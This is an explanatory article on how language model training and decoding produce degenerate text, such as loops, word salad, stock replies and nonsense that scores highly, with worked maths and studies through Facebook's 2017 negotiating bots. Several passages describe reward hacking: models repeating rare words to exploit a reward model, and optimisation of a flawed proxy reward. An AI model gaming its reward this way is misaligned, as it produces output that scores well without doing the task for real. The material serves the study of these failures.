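# Degenerate outputs from reward and likelihood optimisation in language model training

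## What counts as degenerate text, and how training can produce it

In machine learning, degenerate output is text that has lost its normal structure or meaning as a result of optimisation. It comes from a language model, a neural network that computes which words are likely to follow a given passage. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to raise some measure, either the probability that the model gives to human writing or a reward for doing a task well. Usually the writing improves as the measure rises, but sometimes the text becomes degenerate even though the measure is rising, and sometimes both get worse. The best-known case is the 2017 Alice and Bob transcript from Facebook's negotiating chatbots, but recent models also produce degenerate text. *LZ Penalty* (2025) includes a screenshot of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck repeating itself in the code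 editor Cursor, and according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), severe looping has returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

The simplest form of degenerate text is the loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With one decoding method, the model produced the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" and then only repeated it, separated by slashes. With another method and the same opening, it produced word salad, nearly grammatical English that makes no sense, in which the animals "speak huge, beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing".

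A bland stock reply makes sense but fits almost any prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives "As an AI language model..." as an example from early chatbots, and Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, list generic and repetitive replies among the limitations of neural dialogue systems. The remaining form is nonsense that scores highly. The score typically comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to rate outputs in place of a person. Lambert describes language models that learn to repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model raises the score for them. In a hypothetical case, a model asked for a summary repeats one obscure word forty times and scores higher than a competent summary would.

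A reader can recognise a loop or word salad from the text alone but needs the score to identify high-scoring nonsense, so one text may fit two categories. Definitions of degeneration also vary. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on text-recognition models, includes generic text, while *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) leaves it out and includes incoherence instead. A definition that covers both is harder to apply, because blandness is a matter of degree and a phrase that spoils a story may be right in a receipt. None of these definitions covers fluent falsehoods or flattery. Unreadable text is not always meaningless, because agents trained together can develop a shared code.

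### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, software picks one of these tokens, appends it and runs the model again on the longer passage. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Because each pick becomes part of the context, a strange token also changes the probabilities of later tokens.

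There are several rules for picking the next token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" would come up about eight times in a hundred. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) calls greedy decoding the simplest strategy. It always takes the most probable token, but this does not guarantee the most probable text. Suppose one first token has probability 0.5 and its best successor 0.4, while another has 0.4 and its best successor 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first pair, with a combined probability of 0.20, and misses the second, with 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once to catch such cases. The same weights produced the unicorn loop under beam search with 32 candidates and the word salad under plain sampling, so a bad output on its own does not show that anything went wrong in the reward stage, or even that there was one.

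The products in that example are likelihoods. The likelihood of a text is the probability that the model assigns to it as a whole, which is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

For "all the" after the opening phrase, this comes to 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, raises the likelihood of a huge body of human writing. The software minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token. A token adds almost nothing to the sum when the model gives it a probability near 1, and its contribution grows large as that probability approaches 0. Every token in the training text therefore supplies a small correction towards what a person wrote.

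Perplexity restates the likelihood on a scale that does not depend on length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A text in which every token had a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while "all the" has a perplexity of about 1.7. Low perplexity means that the text was predictable to the model, but predictable text isn't necessarily good. The degenerate samples in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* had surprisingly low perplexity.

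Where perplexity describes a particular text, entropy describes the spread of the next-token probabilities before the software has picked anything:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over all the tokens $v$ that could come next. For a vocabulary of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", each with probability one third, the entropy is 1.10 (using natural logarithms), the highest value three tokens allow. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. If they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.11, and sampling will produce "yes" nearly every time, much as greedy decoding would.

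### Training on a reward

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To make it do a job, developers often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own output. In this setting, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token. Software samples one or more responses from the policy, a scorer gives each response a number, and an update changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The updated policy then produces the next batch. The score may come from a reward model, a program that checks whether a final answer is right (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR), or the result of a game.

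The usual update is a policy gradient. It raises the probability of sampled tokens that led to above-average reward and lowers that of the others:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\theta$ is the set of weights. $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$, and the gradient of this probability is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets the sign and size of the move. If four responses to a prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25 each.

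Lambert explains that the simpler algorithms assign the same advantage to every token of a response. So if the winning response contained a clumsy phrase that didn't contribute to its success, the update makes that phrase more likely too. Such accidents should cancel out over enough samples, but a real run uses a limited number at each step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used alternative, uses an additional network to estimate a separate value for each token.

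This is a large change from pretraining. The policy now learns from its own writing, and no human sentence need enter the cycle at any point. Ordinary language survives because the policy starts out with it, and because the scorer or some additional term in the objective favours it. The standard additional term is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy saved before reinforcement learning began. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

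$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$P$ is the policy's distribution and $Q$ is the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy that has sharpened to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 0.28. A policy that instead puts 0.98 on "maybe" and 0.01 on each of the others has the same entropy, but its divergence is 2.16, nearly eight times as large. Entropy measures only how narrow a policy has become, whereas the divergence also depends on whether it has narrowed onto outputs to which the reference model gives low probability, which include most gibberish.

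Training then maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point but slows gains in reward. Lambert notes that many training set-ups for reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

### What "the training got stuck" can mean

"The training got stuck" is a common but ambiguous explanation for why a run of this kind ends in gibberish. *DharmaOCR* describes models trapped in "local high-probability loops". These loops occur during generation, when the weights are fixed, and a different random draw may get the text out of them. Applied to training, "stuck" can refer to four different conditions, some of which do not involve being stuck.

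To help sort them, one can write a plain version that does the same job as a garbled output and run the scorer on both.

Training can get stuck at a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. For example, a chatbot might answer every question with an evasion that earns a reward of 0.3. A proper answer would earn 1, but half-formed attempts earn 0, so each small step towards answering lowers the reward. Very low entropy has much the same effect without a true optimum. If the policy gives the better answer a one-in-a-million chance, training almost never samples that answer and so almost never reinforces it. However, a local optimum does not fully explain gibberish, because a chatbot can be stuck at one and still evade questions in flawless English. Something else has to explain why the text at this particular optimum is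 garbled. Evidence for a local optimum would be a reward that holds steady below what the plain version earns, together with a second run, from a different starting point, that reaches a higher reward.

Alternatively, the reward may not depend on wording. A program that checks only the final number in a solution gives the same score to a clear derivation and a garbled one, and a reward for the items won in a negotiation is the same whatever sentences won them. When an update happens to favour an odd wording, nothing in the reward corrects it, so oddities accumulate. Researchers call the result language drift, the movement of a pretrained model's wording or word meanings away from human usage. The model may still be doing very well at the task, even as well as possible. Equal scores for garbled and plain versions, together with repeated runs that drift in different directions, would suggest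 that the reward does not depend on wording.

A flawed scorer may give garbled text the highest score, rather than merely scoring it the same as plain text. Optimisation that produces garbled text has then succeeded at the wrong objective. This is the extreme form of over-optimisation, which means raising a proxy reward past the point where the quality it stands for begins to fall. It differs in practice from a local optimum because the usual remedies for a local optimum, longer training and wider exploration, would only find the flaw sooner or exploit it more thoroughly. If a garbled version outscores the plain one but human readers prefer the plain one, that suggests the scorer is flawed.

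Finally, the updates may have broken the model. A policy gradient is reliable only near the current weights, so too large a step can produce behaviour that no reward favours. For this reason, PPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. Errors in calculating the update can do similar damage. Many systems generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and if the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens (a training-inference mismatch), the update makes the wrong correction. A model damaged in these ways is not at an optimum, even a local one, and its reward was higher before the damage. An abrupt fall in both reward and readability would favour this explanation. The evidence would be stronger if general-knowledge scores, which post-training normally barely changes, also fell by the 10 to 20 points that Lambert associates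 with a badly broken set-up.

A single run can pass through more than one of these conditions. Initially harmless drift may lead the policy to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable, and training then reinforces high-scoring nonsense. A bad update may also collapse the policy's entropy, leaving it too narrow to recover. The final gibberish would look much the same either way, so finding the cause requires comparing earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from around the point where the text first began to go wrong.

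## Repetition, blandness and stray text from likelihood objectives

Models trained only to give human writing a high likelihood, with no reward stage, also produce loops and word salad. Part of the cause is simple probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only $0.6^{100}$, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and about 97% of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads.

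Even with a perfect model of the coin, a search for the most probable sequence will return 100 heads. Text is similar. Most words in a sentence are fairly predictable, but writers occasionally use an improbable one, such as a name or a figure, and a long text without any would be very odd.

### Searching for the most probable text

Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the openings of web documents, generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method, and compared them with the human originals. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

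| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The perplexities show that the model assigns human writing a far lower probability than the loops, so searching more thoroughly than beam search for high-probability text would only move the output further from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap is a property of language itself, since people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem. That was too pessimistic about ordinary chat models, which looped less as they grew and as their training data improved, according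 to work cited in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*.

Plain sampling rarely loops, but it produces stray text. At each step, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they come up too often. If their probabilities add up to 2% per step, the chance of picking at least one of them over 200 steps is about 98%. The model then continues from the stray token. One sample about stranded whales included a made-up species called the "umidauda".

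Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, removes this tail. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities and samples from the set. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", a p of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92, and drops "that". The set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when it is spread over many, whereas a fixed limit of 40 tokens keeps too many in the first case and too few in the second. On a score that combines human ratings with statistical tests, nucleus sampling reached 0.97 and plain sampling 0.67. A fixed limit of 640 tokens reached 0.94, so much of the gain comes from simply cutting off the tail.

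The most probable output of a translation model is often the empty string. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) cites an exhaustive search by Stahlberg and Byrne that returned the empty string in more than half of cases. A model ends a text by producing a special stop token, and each token before it multiplies the text's likelihood by a number below 1. If the stop token has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable than a 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7, because $0.7^{20}$ is only about 0.0008.

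Beam search produces good translations when it keeps a few candidates, but worse ones as it searches more thoroughly. Meister and colleagues scored English–French translations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The score was 36.4 with 5 candidates, 32.8 with 100 and 14.7 with 500. A narrow beam does better partly because it keeps only the few most probable openings, so it discards an empty translation before the longer ones have lost enough probability to fall below it.

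Their own answer is that beam search solves a different problem from the one it appears to solve. They define the surprisal of a token, $u_t$, as its negative log-probability, and consider the objective

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\sum_t\left(u_t(y_t)-\min_v u_t(v)\right)^2$$

The penalty grows when a token is much more surprising than the best one available at that step. When $\lambda$ is zero, the solution is the most probable text, which may be empty. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the solution becomes the text that greedy decoding produces. A version of the penalty for sets of texts gives beam search. Meister and colleagues connect this to the hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. With penalties of this kind, BLEU stayed near 36 even with 500 candidates.

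The account works better for translation than for stories. A repetitive loop spreads information evenly because every token in it has a surprisal close to zero, whereas the token probabilities in Holtzman and colleagues' human text fluctuate. Meister and colleagues limit the hypothesis to choices between sentences with roughly the same content. Translations of the same source sentence meet this condition, but continuations of a story opening need not. Even in translation, the two penalties that measured evenness most directly performed worst.

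### Faults of decoding and faults of training

So far, the decoder alone could be at fault. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) tested whether training also contributes by keeping the decoder the same and changing the training objective of a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They first looked at single predictions after human text, where the model had no earlier output of its own to copy. The model's top-ranked word had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human writer used.

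This comparison is weaker evidence of a training fault than it seems. A perfect model of the biased coin would rank heads first every time, although only 60% of tosses are heads. Similarly, a model's top predictions could repeat earlier words too often even if all its probabilities were right. A better test would add up the probabilities the model gives to all earlier words and compare the total with 49%.

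Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr)-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The first term penalises the probability of each token in a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens, here all those that have already appeared in the passage except the true next token $x_t$. The second term is ordinary likelihood training on $x_t$. Before weighting by $\alpha$, an unwanted token adds about 0.1 to the loss when its probability is 0.1 and about 2.3 when its probability is 0.9. In this version the context is always human text, so Welleck and colleagues added a second stage. The model writes 100 tokens after a 50-token opening, and the loss penalises any token that belongs to a phrase the model has already used. This stage took only 1,500 updates.

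Under greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word phrases in the original model's continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. The token-level penalty reduced this to 28.3%, and both stages together reduced it to 5.8%. Perplexity barely changed, from 25.6 to 26.7, so it could not have shown which model repeated itself. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original's in 82% of comparisons. When the original model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the new model's text in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

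Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective is a primary cause of degeneration. Their experiment does not quite establish this, since a penalty on repetition should reduce repetition whatever the cause. It does show that changing the training can fix much of what looks like a decoding fault. One of their comparisons suggests how loops arise. The second stage on its own cut duplicate phrases from 44.2% to 13.7%, while the share of top predictions that repeated an earlier word fell only from 62.7% to 60.9%. The model was still almost as likely to repeat single words, but this led to long loops much less often.

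### How a loop sustains itself

A loop grows out of a single repetition because each repeat makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, regardless of length, including phrases sampled at random.

A model can learn from ordinary data that repetition makes further repetition more likely. Suppose one document in a thousand repeats a phrase forever, and in all the others each occurrence has a 30% chance of being followed by another. One repeat is only weak evidence that the document is the endless kind. But an ordinary document has only a 0.07% chance of producing six repeats in a row, so after six the endless kind is slightly more likely, and the chance of another repeat has risen to about 70%. After ten repeats, that chance is above 99%. A well-trained model should make this inference even when it generated the first few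 repeats itself.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* describes a controlled test of the idea. The researchers trained small networks to walk through artificial graphs, and in one version they replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth forever. The probability of going back rose towards 1 the longer that model had been looping, but stayed roughly constant in the version without those examples.

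Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked inside a reasoning model with 14 billion weights. When a loop began, the entropy of the next-token probabilities fell abruptly towards zero. (The weights are fixed during generation, whereas entropy collapse in reinforcement learning develops over many weight updates.) They also found that the model drew mostly on the very start of the text and the most recent tokens, so it had little else to use once the recent tokens were repetitive.

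The loop had often started before the model repeated any sentence word for word. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal representation of them and found the model cycling through the same few groups in different words. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which typically open a new attempt at a problem, became unusually frequent just before the exact repetition began.

### Stock replies and the hardest step

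Early dialogue models had a related problem in that they tended to give bland replies. Li, Galley and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016), cited by Meister and colleagues. The replies were bland partly because, again, the most probable output is not typical. Suppose a user asks a model about its weekend, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9% to each of a hundred specific answers and 10% to "I don't know". Sampling produces a specific answer nine times out of ten, but a decoder that picks the most probable reply outputs "I don't know" every time.

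Likelihood training can add to this. When the model cannot infer from the conversation which specific answer fits, training spreads probability over all the candidates, while the stock reply keeps its full share because it fits everywhere. Welleck and colleagues note that every generative model entered in ConvAI2, a 2018 dialogue competition, used common words too often and rare words too seldom.

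The same arithmetic helps explain why reasoning models loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* includes a proof that if a learner cannot tell $n$ difficult steps apart, and an easy step occurs in the training data with probability $p$, then the learner's best prediction gives the easy step probability $p$ and each difficult step $(1-p)/n$. In a chain of thought, the easy step might be restating a fact or starting again.

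The researchers tested this on a graph in which five paths leave a junction and only one leads to the goal. The training walks took the correct step with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner that always took the most probable step would go straight to the goal. A learner that could not tell the paths apart would give each a probability of 0.14 and going back 0.3, so it would always go back. The trained network behaved much like the second learner, reaching the goal in 5.5% of cases with greedy decoding, well below the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the correct one easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

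Training was clearly at fault here, because greedy decoding of the correct probabilities would not have looped. In a variant where all five choices really were equally good, the network still made small errors and favoured the same paths on each return. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into loops and reached the goal in 44% of cases, while sampling reached it in about 99%. These results are from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers retrained the small networks after a reader found a software error, which did not affect their measurements of full-size models.

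### Looping in models from 2025 and 2026

For those measurements, the researchers gave open reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, looped in 76% of responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have looped at the same rate. In one case the researchers gave the teacher the student's chain of thought up to just before the loop began, and the teacher continued without looping.

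Models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of those at the easiest. In Microsoft's Phi-4, the only model family that allowed a comparison, a reasoning model looped about as often after a light round of reinforcement learning as before.

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a harder test with 700 problems that require long exact arithmetic or many nested steps, such as square roots and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They ran it on open models and on commercial ones from 2025.

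| Model | Looped on AIME 2025 | Looped on LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.67% | 62.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.00% | 56.29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.67% | 50.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.33% | 29.29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.33% | 27.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00% | 30.72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0.00% | 17.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0.00% | 5.29% |
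| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 0.00% | 4.71% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a rate of 3.33% is a single loop. LoopBench shows the differences between models more clearly, but its tasks were chosen to cause loops, so its rates are a poor guide to everyday use. All the models sometimes repeated strings of digits, but it was mostly the reasoning models that repeated sentences. Repeated sentences account for 37 of the 56 percentage points in the loop rate of the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, and none of the 18 points for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

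Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and model size. This is compatible with the AIME results if larger models loop less than smaller ones that learned from the same data, but size matters less than how a model was trained. The AIME comparison was within families, and in Duan and colleagues' own figures, looping falls steadily with size in the DeepSeek family, from 62% to 50%, and stays flat only in the Qwen3 family.

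Both groups tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random. A temperature of 0 is greedy decoding, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures reduced looping in both studies, but LoopBench's digit loops persisted even at a temperature of 1. On AIME, the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher after the loops had largely gone. Randomness can get a model out of a loop, but the model still hasn't learned the step it was missing.

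### Lowering the probability of bad text

Unlikelihood training is one of several methods that push the probability of unwanted text down. The most common is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Its loss for a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

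where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off as the margin between the replies grows.

DPO can work well against repetition loops. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports three kinds of failure in a deployed system, with repetition rates of 13–30%, 60% and 45%. After DPO training, the rates were 0%, 2% and 0%. Each kind had only 25 to 30 test cases, so a true rate of around 10% could still produce a result of zero.

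But the loss depends only on the margin between the two replies. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −10, and after training the chosen reply is at −12 and the rejected one at −20. The margin has grown from 0 to 8, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37, but the chosen reply has become about 7.4 times less likely. The lost probability must have gone to other replies, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

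Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the replies that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if much worse. To see where the probability goes, they trained models on one prompt with one-word replies. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

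This results from how a model represents words. It stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and scores the token by how well its vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves the internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. In a toy case, "No" is chosen, "Never" is rejected, and each word has two numbers, the first for how affirmative it is: "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.2, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (0.2, 1). Moving the state in this direction changes the score of "Yes" by +0.2, "No" by −0.2 and "Never" by −1.24. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. In real training the vectors for "No" and "Never" also change, which pushes the score of "No" back up somewhat.

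Training on pairs of similar replies is therefore risky, and safety training can contain many such pairs. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were already refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate rose instead when they kept only the 5% of pairs whose internal representations were least alike. Adding an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen reply also prevented the drop, though the refusal rate rose less than with filtering.

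A harmful answer can be fluent, so none of this is gibberish. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO generally improves models, which suggests that displacement is often benign. Displacement is relevant to degenerate text because lowering the probability of one reply can make another more likely, even though no one chose it.

Pushing probability down also makes the model's output narrower. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces its score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, one large step against the last changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The first token gains what the others lose, although nothing was wrong with the second and third. Researchers call this the squeezing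 effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, it occurs in DPO when the rejected reply is already easy to reject, because the update against it can remain large and noisy even though the loss is small.

### Collapse in unlearning

The danger is greatest when training only lowers the probability of text. Developers sometimes want a trained model to forget particular texts, such as those containing private information. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make those texts less likely. Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds because a token's probability cannot exceed 1, but gradient ascent can continue to lower the logarithm of that probability without limit. If it continues for too long, the whole model deteriorates, not just its memory of the texts. *Negative Preference Optimization*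 (2024) calls this catastrophic collapse.

The method proposed there, NPO for short, is DPO without the chosen reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to that lower bound. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) attributes it to the weighting of the updates, which shrink as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Both explanations describe the same property.

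For a single unwanted token that starts at a probability of 0.5, one can calculate how hard each method pushes its score down:

| Probability of the unwanted token | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | Unlikelihood penalty, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Gradient ascent pushes a token's probability down hardest when it is already near zero and there is nothing left to gain, whereas the other two methods almost stop at that point. NPO's protection depends on $\beta$, however. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which used $\beta = 0.9$, notes that NPO becomes plain gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

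Smaller updates limit the damage, but they don't determine what the model writes in place of the forgotten text, and NPO has no term for that. Unlikelihood training includes one by combining each penalty with ordinary likelihood training on the word a person wrote.

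## Facebook's negotiating chatbots of 2017

Likelihood training on human text also helped fix the negotiating chatbots that Facebook's AI laboratory built in 2017. The researchers rewarded the bots for good deals, and in some early runs the bots stopped writing coherent English. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) mentions that failure in only one sentence because the paper is about the system that worked. Most of what outsiders know about the failed runs comes from one transcript and a few remarks to reporters.

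### The bargaining game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to divide it by exchanging messages. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pool. Every type of item is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. When one player declares the negotiation finished, each separately records who gets what. Both score zero if their records conflict, or if they give up without a deal, which they may do after ten turns.

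Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 15 cents a dialogue to play the game with each other, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. The resulting 5,808 dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. Players agreed on a deal 80% of the time and scored 6.0 on average.

The chatbot was a recurrent neural network, which reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary. Lewis and colleagues first trained it to imitate the workers by maximising the likelihood of their dialogues, given one player's items and values. A separate part of the network read the finished dialogue and recorded the division. The network learned all its English from a few thousand conversations about books, hats and balls. When two copies of it negotiated with each other, 76% of their messages matched a message in the training data word for word.

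The imitation model wrote fluently but accepted offers too readily. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so acceptance often has the higher likelihood even when a counter-offer would earn more. They used reinforcement learning to try to correct this, training the model on its score in the game.

### One negotiation through an update

In the reinforcement stage, agent A negotiates with agent B, and an update then changes A's weights according to the points A won. The method is REINFORCE, an early and simple policy gradient. Each token $x_t$ that A wrote receives a weight:

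$$R(x_t)=\gamma^{T-t}\left(r^A(o)-\mu\right)$$

Here $r^A(o)$ is A's score for the final division $o$, and $\mu$ is the running average of scores so far. $T$ is the length of the dialogue, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which was 0.95, gives more weight to tokens near the end. This weight takes the place of the advantage in the policy gradient, and the update covers only the tokens that A wrote. (Lewis and colleagues also print a sum over those tokens in this formula, but the sum belongs only in the gradient.)

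Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. To A, the book is worth 4, each hat 3 and the balls nothing. To B, the book is worth 4, the hats nothing and each ball 2. A writes "i want the book and the hats", B writes "deal", and both record the same division. A scores 10 and B scores 6.

If A's running average is 6, the bracket in the formula comes to 4. The word "hats", four tokens before the end of the dialogue, gets a weight of 4 × 0.95⁴, or about 3.3, and "i", ten tokens before the end, gets about 2.4. The update makes every word of A's message more probable in that context. It does not reinforce "deal", because that token is B's.

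If B records a different division, both score zero, the bracket comes to −6, and the same English sentence becomes less probable, with a weight of about −4.9 on "hats". If A had instead written "i i book hats hats" and B had still accepted and recorded the same division, the bracket would again have been 4, because A's choice of words affects the score only through the deal that follows.

### The divergence from English and the repair

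Lewis and colleagues first let both agents learn, and report that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". Facebook added in a blog post on the project that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Neither account includes an example of this language or the number of updates before it appeared.

The published system has two safeguards. First, Lewis and colleagues froze agent B as a copy of the imitation model, so that only A learned. Training with a partner that has fixed, human-like habits favours intelligible output from A. Second, after every four reinforcement updates, they made one supervised update using ordinary likelihood training on a batch of 16 human examples.

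Only one update in five was supervised, but these updates could have pulled the model towards human wording as strongly as reinforcement pulled it towards points. The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was 0.1 for reinforcement and 0.5 for supervised updates, and the software capped the gradient at the same length in both. With plain gradient steps at that cap, four reinforcement updates could move the weights by at most 0.4 units in total, while one supervised update could move them by up to 0.5.

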